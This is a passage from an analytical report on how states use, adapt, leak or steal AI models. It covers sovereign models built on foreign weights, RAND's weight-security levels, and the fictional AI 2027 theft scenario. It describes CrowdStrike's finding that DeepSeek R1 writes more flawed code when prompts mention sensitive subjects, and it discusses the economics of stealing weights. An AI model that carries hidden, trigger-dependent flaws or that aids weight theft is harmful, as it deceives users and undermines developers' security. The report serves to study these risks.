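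The foreign model with the longest record inside Iran's security services is FindFace, a facial recognition system from the Russian company NtechLab. It is in daily use, and it was obtained under licence rather than by download or theft. Leaked company records, which the journalism group Forbidden Stories published in March 2026, indicate that Iranian firms have used it since 2019. A firm headed by a member of the Revolutionary Guards later distributed the licences, including to companies that supply the intelligence ministry. Recorded Future judges that Iranian authorities very likely used FindFace against the protesters of January 2026, although nobody has documented that directly.

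The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* (2026) argues that open-weight models are the greater danger because Iran could run them where no company is watching. The warning is sound, but the cases the paper takes from Anthropic all involve Claude, and it says only that Iran "may be deploying" open models. In one case, an Iran-allied weapons team in Houthi-held Yemen used Claude to work on guidance software. Its rocket test apparently failed, but the team also built a simulation toolkit that works offline, so it still had a useful tool after losing access to Claude.

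### Whether a frontier-sized model mattered

| Case | Model | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Qwen, 32 billion weights | Hugging Face |
| Russian espionage group | Claude | Hosted service |
| Modified Shahed | Unnamed vision model | A board on the drone |
| T-pro 2.0 | Adapted Qwen, 32 billion weights | One H100 |
| Iranian research on naval forces | Claude | Hosted service |
| Iranian facial recognition | FindFace | Under licence in Iran |

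Claude is the only model in these cases that was anywhere near the frontier, and the Russian and Iranian operators used it as customers. Anthropic found no use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in either operation. The models that the two states ran themselves were small. The gains were mostly faster hacking and research, a drone that can finish its flight under jamming, and, for a Russian bank, a good Russian-language model at a small fraction of the usual training cost.

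None of the cases involves a Russian or Iranian agency running a model of K3's size on its own accelerators. This is weaker evidence that no agency does so than it looks, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can see what their own customers do and publish the worst cases, but they would not see an open model running on a closed network in Moscow or Tehran. A lack of hardware would not have prevented this in Russia, since Yandex's known machines could run K3 for thousands of officials if the state took them over.

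LAMEHUG, the modified Shahed and the fighting between February and June 2026 all came before Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026. The PLA typically allows three to six months for delivery of an AI system. On that schedule, a Russian ministry that ordered a system based on K3 on the day of release would receive it between late October 2026 and late January 2027.

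## National models built on foreign weights

T-Bank adapted Qwen for its own business. Several governments adapt foreign models as public policy, usually under the name "sovereign AI". The term has no agreed definition, but most governments that use it want AI that no foreign company or government can take away. The goal became more urgent in June 2026, when an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide.

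### How many governments do it

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its Sovereign AI Index in April 2026. The first edition listed 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, and 50 of them were language models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's authors, reports that developers disclosed how they made 40 of the 50. Of those 40 projects, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 trained a model from scratch and 4 did both. Llama was the base 14 times, Mistral's French models 7 times, Google's Gemma 6 times and Qwen 5 times. Some projects used more than one.

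An August update raised the total to 184 projects, of which about 63 were models. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, only 25 of these have a disclosed base model, and Llama still appears in 14. Another 21 are trained from scratch, which leaves at least 17 whose origins are undisclosed. A government that depends on American chips might prefer not to disclose a Chinese base, so the index may undercount Qwen.

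Three-fifths of the known foreign base models are American, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds national models built on Qwen in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. National projects almost never used Chinese models before 2025.

### SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. This was more of an addition than a change of supplier, because AI Singapore had already used Google's Gemma and went on using it, although TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented it as a switch. Since then it has also built on models from Nvidia.

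| Version | Base | What AI Singapore added |
|---|---|---|
| v3.5 | Llama and Gemma 2 | Continued pre-training on regional text |
| v4 | Gemma 3, Qwen3, and Switzerland's Apertus | About 500 billion tokens for Gemma and 100 billion for Qwen |
| v4.5 (May 2026) | Qwen3.6-27B | Distillation from Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5-397B |
| v4.8 (September 2026) | Nvidia's Nemotron 3, with 30 billion and 120 billion weights | 150 billion tokens for the smaller model and 33.5 billion for the larger, then distillation |

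The token counts for v4 come from *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival regional model. Continued pre-training means training a finished model on more text, with the same method as in pre-training. Alibaba helped train the Qwen version of v4, and AI Singapore trained the Gemma version on Google's cloud, so Alibaba and Google both provided more than the weights.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) is the best documented version. AI Singapore trained the larger model on text for 187 hours using 32 Nvidia H200s. About half or more of the text came from question-and-answer sets, translations, code and worked reasoning. In a second stage, which took a day on about 112 H200s, the model generated its own answers and was trained to match, token by token, the predictions of a Nemotron model with 550 billion weights. Finally, AI Singapore merged the result with Nvidia's original weights.

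AI Singapore tested the models on SEA-HELM, its own benchmark, which covers seven languages and relies on native speakers to write or check the questions. The smaller model rose from 46.9 to 51.6 and the larger from 49.3 to 63.4. Most of the larger model's gain came from two languages:

| Language | Nemotron 3, 120 billion weights | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
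| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |

Burmese and Tamil account for about three-fifths of the total improvement, while Indonesian, which Nvidia's model already handled well, hardly improved. Adaptation seems to help most where the original developer gave a language little attention. However, the larger model became slightly worse at following instructions in Filipino, and the smaller one became worse at it in Indonesian and Thai.

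Even after the gain, Burmese is far behind, partly because of the tokenizer Nvidia chose, which AI Singapore kept. A tokenizer is the table that splits text into tokens. For Tamil, Khmer and Lao, the smaller model's tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, so the same document takes more compute to process and fills more of the model's context window. AI Singapore could change the table, as T-Bank did when it added Cyrillic entries to Qwen's vocabulary, but it would have to retrain parts of the model that depend on it.

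### K2 Think

K2 Think comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Its first version, released in September 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team fine-tuned the model on a public collection of worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers. When the finished system answers a question, a separate model first writes a plan, K2 Think produces three answers, and another model picks the best.

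| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 79.3 | 72.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 77.7 |
| With a plan and three attempts | 90.8 | 81.2 |

K2 Think averaged 68.0 percent across four sets of competition mathematics problems, two of them from AIME. That was higher than DeepSeek V3.1 (64.4) and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B (67.2), both several times larger, but K2 Think had three attempts at each question and the others had one. With a single attempt and no plan, it averaged 63.6, behind both. That is still impressive for a model with 32 billion weights, but it does not make K2 Think the best open model at mathematics. In programming and general science, K2 Think trailed GPT-OSS 120B even with three attempts.

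The second version, K2 Think V2, no longer uses Qwen. MBZUAI (2026) announced it in January. It has 70 billion weights and is built on K2-V2, a base model the university trained itself. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the base beats Qwen2.5-72B and comes close to the much larger Qwen3-235B. MBZUAI also published the complete training data.

The switch away from Qwen took only four months, which suggests that Qwen was never meant to be permanent. Cheng and colleagues had built the first version partly to learn methods they could apply to their own models. They chose Qwen2.5-32B because its developer had not yet trained it to reason, so any improvement would come from their work. A state with money and researchers can use someone else's weights for practice while its own model is still in training. The UAE has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to a report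 cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

### What adaptation costs

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey estimate that a fine-tuned national model costs single-digit millions of dollars, and they expect a frontier model in late 2027 to cost one to three billion. Both figures are rough, to an order of magnitude, but individual projects give some idea of how the money is spent.

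The final training of the larger SEA-LION v4.8 took about 8,700 H200 chip-hours, which would have cost about $26,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. This leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which probably cost far more.

South Korea's government, by contrast, backs models trained from scratch. According to CNAS, the phone company SK Telecom trained its 519-billion-weight model A.X K1 on 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips for about 73 days. That comes to roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours.

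| Project | Method | Final training | Estimated cost of that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8, larger model | Adapted Nemotron 3 | 8,700 chip-hours | $26,000 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | Adapted Qwen3.5-397B | Three weeks | Under $450,000 |
| A.X K1 | From scratch | 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours | $5 million to $8 million |

On these figures, A.X K1's final run cost two or three hundred times as much as SEA-LION's and more than ten times as much as Thomson's. But a state can also train its own model from scratch without spending billions. A model well below the frontier takes a few million dollars in computing, plus the much larger cost of people and experiments. CNAS notes that about two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion weights and that all are far behind the frontier.

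These models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

### Thomson: continuing the training of an open model

The strongest evidence that adaptation can add general ability comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news information and developed its Thomson models with Imperial College London and others. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) argue that other institutions could follow the same method. At most three dozen engineers and scientists worked on the project, using no more than 368 Nvidia B200s. It took three months from the first experiments with the base model and cost about $40 million, including research the team expects to reuse.

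They started from Qwen3.5-397B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason and follow instructions. Training such a model further can make it forget things, so they trained in stages and checked for lost abilities after each one:

1. They changed the model's answers on political subjects.
2. They continued its pre-training on 200 billion tokens, selected and rewritten from a collection of 19 trillion, then merged the new weights with the old ones to recover lost abilities.
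3. They trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning on long research tasks.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |

Thomson's overall average is just below that of Claude Opus 4.8 (79.5) and above that of Kimi K3 (75.7). The average weights 24 tests equally, but the political test has a large influence on it. Without that test, Thomson's gain over its base model shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.7, and its lead over K3 almost disappears (77.7 against 77.6). K3 is about seven times larger and costs more to run, but a ministry that had downloaded it in July would have had a model about as capable as Thomson, and much better at coding, without training anything.

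National models generally risk being overtaken by newer base models. Three months of work can clearly improve on the base model, but another company may publish a better one in that time. Thomson's advantage is larger in the fields it was trained for, and the same would probably be true for a government with good private data. In a blind test, experts preferred Thomson's answers to those of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, most clearly on legal questions, but Thomson had access to the company's legal databases and the others had only the web.

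### Inherited politics

A base model brings its developer's political limits with it. On Chen and colleagues' neutrality test, the Chinese models Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 51.5, 33.5 and 31.3, while the two American models, both from Anthropic, scored about 82 to 83. But GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, scored 91.0, so Chinese origin alone does not determine the score. The test measures how closely a model matches the team's idea of neutrality, and language models judge the answers, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 33 and 91 is too big to dismiss for those reasons.

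Retraining removed most of the slant. The team wrote one set of prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour and another that did not, and recorded the model's internal state just before it answered each one. Then they subtracted the averages:

direction = average state on sensitive prompts − average state on neutral prompts

The developers found a direction inside the model associated with slanted answers and scaled it to a standard length. They edited the weights to suppress this direction, tuning the edit to change other behaviour as little as possible. They then trained the model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one followed the Public AI Constitution, an openly drafted set of principles.

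This edit alone raised Qwen's neutrality score from 51.5 to 85.3, and the later stages raised it to 97.3. General ability stayed within a point on the team's internal tests. However, the model's score on a robustness test fell from 66.7 to 42.2, and its score on a test of resistance to hostile prompts fell from 95.9 to 78.8. The later stages recovered most of both losses, but not all. A government that made only this first edit might get a politically balanced model that was easier to misuse.

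Neglect can also leave a model without safeguards. AI Singapore's page for the Qwen version, *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to its users.

A government could also use this method to replace Beijing's preferred answers with its own, and its citizens might find the new slant no easier to detect than Beijing's.

### Defects that nobody is looking for

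Thomson's researchers could fix the political answers because they knew which subjects to test. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported a problem in DeepSeek's R1 that would be much harder to anticipate. CrowdStrike's researchers ran the published weights themselves, so DeepSeek's website filters did not affect the results. They gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer, sometimes mentioning subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. A language model then graded the code for serious security flaws.

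When the prompt did not say what the code was for, 19 percent of the programs R1 wrote had a serious flaw, compared with 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models rarely refused.

The refusals are the stronger result because the difference is so large. The Tibet figure is less certain. The researchers ran each task five times, so 27.2 percent is 68 flawed programs out of 250, compared with about 48 normally. A gap that size would be unlikely by chance for one description, but CrowdStrike tried more than a hundred and highlighted the worst, so the real effect is probably smaller.

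CrowdStrike found no sign that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. It suggested that training R1 to avoid certain subjects might have had side effects on its other work, which is plausible but untested. The study does not cover Qwen or any other model used as a base for national models.

The design matters more for governments than the exact percentage. An ordinary coding test would have missed the problem, because it appears only when the prompt mentions a particular subject. A ministry that fine-tunes a base model on tax forms would change how the model handles tax forms, but might leave this kind of behavior in place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge early research suggesting that some properties from pre-training survive later training, though they think developers have little reason to protect harmless properties from being trained away.

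On this evidence, fine-tuning can remove a known bias on known subjects, though it makes the model somewhat worse in other ways. It can also add languages and specialist skills. It cannot assure the new owner that the model is free of faults they have not thought to look for. The best available check is CrowdStrike's method of giving the model the same task many times and changing only the subject. A government can also test the code the model writes with ordinary security tools, which will catch a flaw whatever caused it.

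Publishing the training data would help only partly. Outsiders could search it for slanted or poisoned text, but they could not read all of its trillions of tokens, and a harmful behavior need not come from any one document. MBZUAI publishes the data for K2-V2, but users of Qwen or Kimi K3 have no such access.

### Control over running and control over training

Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish inference sovereignty, a state's ability to run a capable model on machines it controls, from training sovereignty, its ability to produce the next model itself. They think most states could achieve inference sovereignty by spending tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware, but that only the United States and China can achieve training sovereignty at the frontier.

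| | SEA-LION v4.8 | K2 Think, first version | K2 Think V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can run it without the base's developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can change how it answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knows what the base learned from | No more than Nvidia discloses | No more than Alibaba discloses | Yes |
| Can make a new base | Not shown by this project | Not shown by this project | Yes, well below the frontier |

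Adapting foreign weights therefore gives a country inference sovereignty but very little of the other kind. Even inference sovereignty is incomplete, because it can depend on American chips. Nvidia supplies the accelerators for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and MBZUAI's public version of K2 Think ran on chips from Cerebras, which is also American. If the supplier's government stops further sales, a government that owns its accelerators can keep using them but cannot easily replace them.

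Hardware is a minor problem for models of SEA-LION's size. AI Singapore's version with 27 billion weights needs about 51 gigabytes of memory and runs on a single H200. For a model like Kimi K3, a state would spend far more on accelerators than on adapting the model, so the low cost of fine-tuning is a poor guide to how many people can use the result.

These states most clearly lack control over the next version. Alibaba or Nvidia decides when to release a new base, which languages its tokenizer favours, how large it is and whether to publish it at all. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters less over time, because an institution can keep training its own copy and after a few rounds has little need of the original. Thomson has been through only one generation, and its coding got worse while frontier models improved, so the claim is still untested. Continued training also leaves the architecture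 and most of the tokenizer unchanged.

Singapore avoids depending on any one supplier. SEA-LION has used base models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Nvidia and the Swiss public sector. AI Singapore owns the regional data and the SEA-HELM tests and can reuse them with each new base, so losing a supplier would mean some months of extra work and perhaps lower quality. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern among companies selling "sovereign" products, most of which rely on foreign technology and let buyers choose which suppliers to depend on.

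This protects Singapore if one company changes its mind, but it would offer less protection if several did so together or if a government restricted the models its allies may use. Even then, Singapore would still have the weights it had already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep lawful copies of the weights, and enough hardware to run them, instead of relying on a website to go on offering them.

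## Leaked and stolen weights

National programmes build on weights that a developer chose to publish. Weights have also leaked without the developer's permission, and a state's spies could steal weights that the company has never released. A stolen model should be worth more than a downloaded one, because the best closed models are months ahead of the open ones. That advantage lasts until someone publishes an equally good model.

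### Two leaks

Meta announced its first Llama models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights, and gave the files only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Hobbyists soon had the smallest version running on laptops. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not remove the ones people had already saved. On 18 July it published Llama 2, a better model, for almost anyone to download. For about four and a half months, then, the leak had given people something they could not get legitimately. The Chinese researchers who built the military chatbot ChatBIT used Llama 2, so they did not need a leak.

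In late January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tried it were surprised by how good it was. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older model the company had made by retraining Llama 2. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy.

Both companies had given the files to outsiders they trusted, and neither leak seems to have involved a break-in. It took only one recipient to leak the files. Any developer that installs a closed model on a customer's own servers, including an army's, takes the same risk.

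### Theft by states, and what officials call theft

The best-known espionage cases at American AI companies concern methods and designs, not weights. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes two. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how the company's systems worked. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Neither is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. This is only weak evidence that no state has stolen such weights, because the thief would want to keep the theft secret and the company might not notice or disclose it.

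American officials and companies often call distillation theft as well. Anthropic writes of "distillation attacks" that "illicitly extract" American innovations. But a lab that distils a closed model gets only its answers, while someone who steals the weights can run the original model where the developer cannot see and can train away its safeguards. A company can try to spot and block customers who distil its model, but that does not protect the weights from theft.

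### RAND's five levels

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set the terms that companies and forecasters still use to discuss weight theft. It defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker that a company at that level can probably stop. The attackers' budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
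|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and the company's own staff | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND puts employees at level 3 with criminal groups, which have far more money, because employees already have access and RAND thought that defending against either takes a similar effort. The most capable states can each run more than a hundred level 4 operations a year but only a handful at level 5, so a company with level 3 security would probably lose its weights to a state that made an ordinary effort. Even for level 5 security, RAND said only that it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attempts.

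RAND also worked out separate requirements for protecting weights in five settings: training, research, use inside the company, sale through an online service, and installation on a customer's premises. Mistral's leak falls under the last setting.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, put OpenAI and Anthropic at security level 2 at the end of 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. He used a stricter definition than RAND's, requiring a company to have a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt to steal its weights within two months. He gave the low rating mainly because of insiders, assuming that about 1,000 people at each company could interact with the weights in their daily work. He made this estimate as an outsider, without inspecting the companies.

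*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* similarly puts most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. Dean forecast that getting from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months, but only with top-priority government help and at a time when he expected AI to be better than people at security work. His anonymous polls at AI security workshops found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Attendees probably worry about theft more than most people, but they also know more about the defences.

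### Since 2024

Anthropic tightened the protection of its weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its stated aim was to stop non-state attackers, which covers part of RAND's level 3.

Views on what needs protecting have also changed. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's security levels from weights to methods, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. They consulted 20 experts in AI and security, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and sorted the ways of stealing methods into 44 types. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

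Methods are much harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give away an important one in conversation. The experts thought that even amateurs could manage several kinds of theft, mostly because of mistakes by the company and its staff. They worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely.

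The defences at the top two levels would restrict employees of AI companies in ways that include limits on foreign travel, a ban on remote work and, at level 5, housing on site. Nobody with access to one of the most sensitive projects could work on another, which would be awkward because AI researchers often combine ideas from several projects. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered costly physical protection essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money. The levels are based on the opinions of 20 people and have not been tested against a real attacker.

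### The theft of Agent-2

The most detailed account of what a theft of weights would do is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dean and colleagues, 2025). It describes a possible future month by month and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The leading American company in the scenario is called OpenBrain, and the leading Chinese one is called DeepCent.

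By mid-2026 in the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to 3 million Nvidia H100 accelerators, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. Huawei supplied 800,000 of the increase, smugglers brought in 450,000, and the other 250,000 were legal imports. The government starts to merge China's AI companies around DeepCent, which is about six months behind OpenBrain.

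The scenario AI 2027 uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that researchers who use AI improve their algorithms as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's Agent-1 starts at 1.5 and reaches 2 after updates. Agent-2, which the company does not release, reaches 3 in January 2027.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese intelligence thinks it may get only one chance to steal a model, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. It could take Agent-1 in 2026, but it waits for a better model, even though the defences may improve in the meantime, and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain detects the theft almost at once. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main data centres off from outside networks. Russia tries to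 steal the same model and fails because it had not invested enough in spying on the right places.

DeepCent can use thousands of copies of Agent-2 as researchers. It can also use them to improve China's accelerators, which are a mixture of types that work poorly together. Within about a month, Agent-2 has them running almost as efficiently as the American ones.

But OpenBrain has the same model and twice the computing power. By March its copies of Agent-2 have found better training methods, and OpenBrain has used them to make Agent-3, so the stolen model is out of date about a month after the theft. In August the two sides compare like this:

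| | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world computing power | 20 percent | Just under 10 percent |
| Progress multiplier | 25 | 10 |
| Time behind | Leads | Two months |

All the American companies together have 70 percent. The authors say that DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. Their other assumptions allow a rough check. They attribute about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms, which AI researchers speed up, and the other half to more computing power, which they do not. With a multiplier of m, the overall speed is then

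overall speed = (m + 1) ÷ 2

OpenBrain's multiplier of 25 gives 13 times the ordinary speed, and DeepCent's multiplier of 10 gives 5.5 times. DeepCent is therefore moving at 42 percent of OpenBrain's pace, close to the half that AI 2027 describes.

By the same formula, being only two months behind does not help DeepCent much. When it was six months behind, OpenBrain's multiplier was between 1.5 and 2, so the gap was worth seven and a half to nine months of progress at the ordinary human speed. During the summer of 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, which makes a two-month gap worth 11 to 26 months of ordinary progress. The theft shortens the gap in calendar time, but the gap in ability still grows, though by less than it would have without the theft.

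### Revisions and objections

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates more than once. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, found that progress on the things it could measure had been about 65 percent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, AI would take over AI research between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of in 2027. Two months later, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his estimate of when AI would replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

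The largest change came in November. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. METR's estimate covers only one company and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

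All of these revisions keep the theft. China also steals Agent-2 in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where it has spies in every leading American company.

One of the failed predictions does affect how a theft would go. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but in February 2026 its authors thought the real leaders were at most two months apart. A thief could therefore choose the company with the weakest security and still get a model almost as good as the best one. A second theft would also be easier. In the scenario, OpenBrain improves its security after the theft, and by July the other American companies are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January, so stealing from them would gain China little. With the real companies so close together, a government would have to protect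 all of them at once.

The scenario may also understate the role of distillation. OpenBrain starts selling Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model, to the public in July 2027. Chinese labs could collect its answers through ordinary accounts and train on them, as several allegedly did with Claude. The scenario has DeepCent training its own models by then but doesn't mention this source of help.

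Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives one side extraordinary powers while everyone else's abilities stay the same. He mainly disputes the ending in which AI kills everyone with a biological weapon, but his point also applies to security. If AI makes hackers much better, it also helps the people who guard the weights. The scenario partly allows for this, since a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic raises the alarm over the theft, but too late to stop it. How attack and defence will compare when both sides have strong AI is still a guess.

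China's research has so far become more open, whereas in the scenario it becomes more secret as the race goes on. *Red Lines* (June 2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong models whose weights anyone can download. These models make a stolen American model less valuable to a Chinese ministry or anyone else.

### How long a stolen model stays valuable

The advantage of stealing a closed model lasts until a free model does the same job, and the thief loses part of that time getting the model to work:

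useful life = date of the open match − date of the theft − time needed to get it running

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which was about as good, 46 days later, on 20 January 2025. *AI 2027* argues in a footnote that the true gap was longer, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and must have had something about as good as R1 a few months before the launch. A spy with access to OpenAI's servers could have taken that earlier model.

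The table uses a three-month head start from stealing early and subtracts either one or four months for setup. One month is roughly what DeepCent needs in the scenario, and four is within the three to six months that the Chinese armed forces usually allow suppliers.

| When the thief gets the weights | Days before R1 | Left after one month of setting up | Left after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
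| At o1's release | 46 | 16 | None |
| Three months before | 136 | 106 | 16 |

How quickly a thief can install a stolen model matters as much as when they steal it. An organisation that takes four months to install a model gains almost nothing from stealing it, even if it gets the file three months before the public learns the model exists. This supports The Cipher Brief's view that unreleased models are most worth protecting.

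Open-weight models have usually taken longer to catch up than they did with o1. GLM-5.2 took four months to match Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, so someone who stole Opus 4.6 on its release date and needed a month to install it would have been ahead of anyone using open-weight models for about three months. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, a stolen one could keep its advantage for years.

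RAND puts the budget of a level 4 operation at up to $10 million, or about $94,000 a day over 106 days. At the level 5 limit of $1 billion, the cost would be more than $9 million a day, and $1 billion would also cover the training costs of several leading models. A state might pay that much for a model that could break into an enemy's networks during a crisis, but it would make little sense to do so for a better office assistant. The thief also has to find the accelerators to run the model. Dean assumes that a frontier model takes up about two terabytes, somewhat more than Kimi K3.

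Some of the value lasts longer than the advantage over free models:

- The model goes on working. A state that has stolen a good translator or programmer still has one after a better free model comes out.
- The thief can study it for weaknesses and use them against the company's customers for as long as they use that model or a close relative.
- It can serve as a teacher. A lab with the weights can distil the model on its own machines, with no accounts for the developer to block.
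- Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

The last two help only a state that also trains models.

### Stealing the methods instead

A thief can use stolen weights immediately without doing any research, but stolen methods are useful only once somebody trains a model with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots follow instructions well. A spy who obtained it before its inventors published it would not have had a chatbot, but a lab with that knowledge could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

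In the *AI 2027* scenario, Russian spies regularly steal American training secrets but gain little from them because Russia has no leading AI project to use them in. In reality, Sber and Yandex train their own models, so stolen methods would help Russia a little, though they would help China far more. A state with no training programme could still sell stolen methods to a state that has one.

RAND's figures give a way to estimate how much time a method saves. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by half about every eight months. If a stolen method lets a lab do the same work with k times less computing power, then

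months saved = 8 × log₂(k)

A method that halves the computing power needed is worth eight months of the field's ordinary progress, and one that cuts it to a quarter is worth 16 months. A lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power would therefore need methods about 27 months ahead of the rival's to match it. Spying can at best make the two labs' methods equal, because the rival keeps using whatever is copied, and the thief would still have only a tenth of the computing power. DeepCent is in much the same position in August 2027, though it has half its rival's computing power rather than a tenth.

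Methods also go out of date, though more slowly than weights, as other labs find the same methods or better ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that this takes from weeks to years. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2024 forecast that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead was wrong, because Chinese open models are only a few months behind and contain real inventions of their own. If labs can rediscover most secrets that quickly, stealing them saves less time than the formula suggests. The formula fits best for methods that are hard to guess from outside, such as how a company prepares its training data.

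| | Weights | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | One finished model | A way to make better models |
| What it needs | Accelerators to run the model | Accelerators, data and researchers to train with |
| When the advantage ends | When somebody publishes an equal model | When others find the same method |
| Size | About two terabytes | Sometimes a page of text |

Dean treats the loss of a single kilobyte, about half a page, as serious if it comes from the most useful ten kilobytes that a company has learned in the past month. He says the weights are about a million times larger, but by his own figures they are two billion times larger.

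Dean expects methods to stay exposed after weights are safe, partly because a company can watch for two terabytes leaving a building but not for half a page in somebody's memory. The other reason is that many people know the methods. Dean assumes that 0.5 to 1 percent of them secretly work for another state, willingly or under pressure, and takes the lower figure from the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. Among 1,000 people, that would be five to ten spies. Even if only 200 people knew the methods, a 1 percent rate would leave a 13 percent chance that none of them was a spy.

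## American and Chinese controls on model access in 2026

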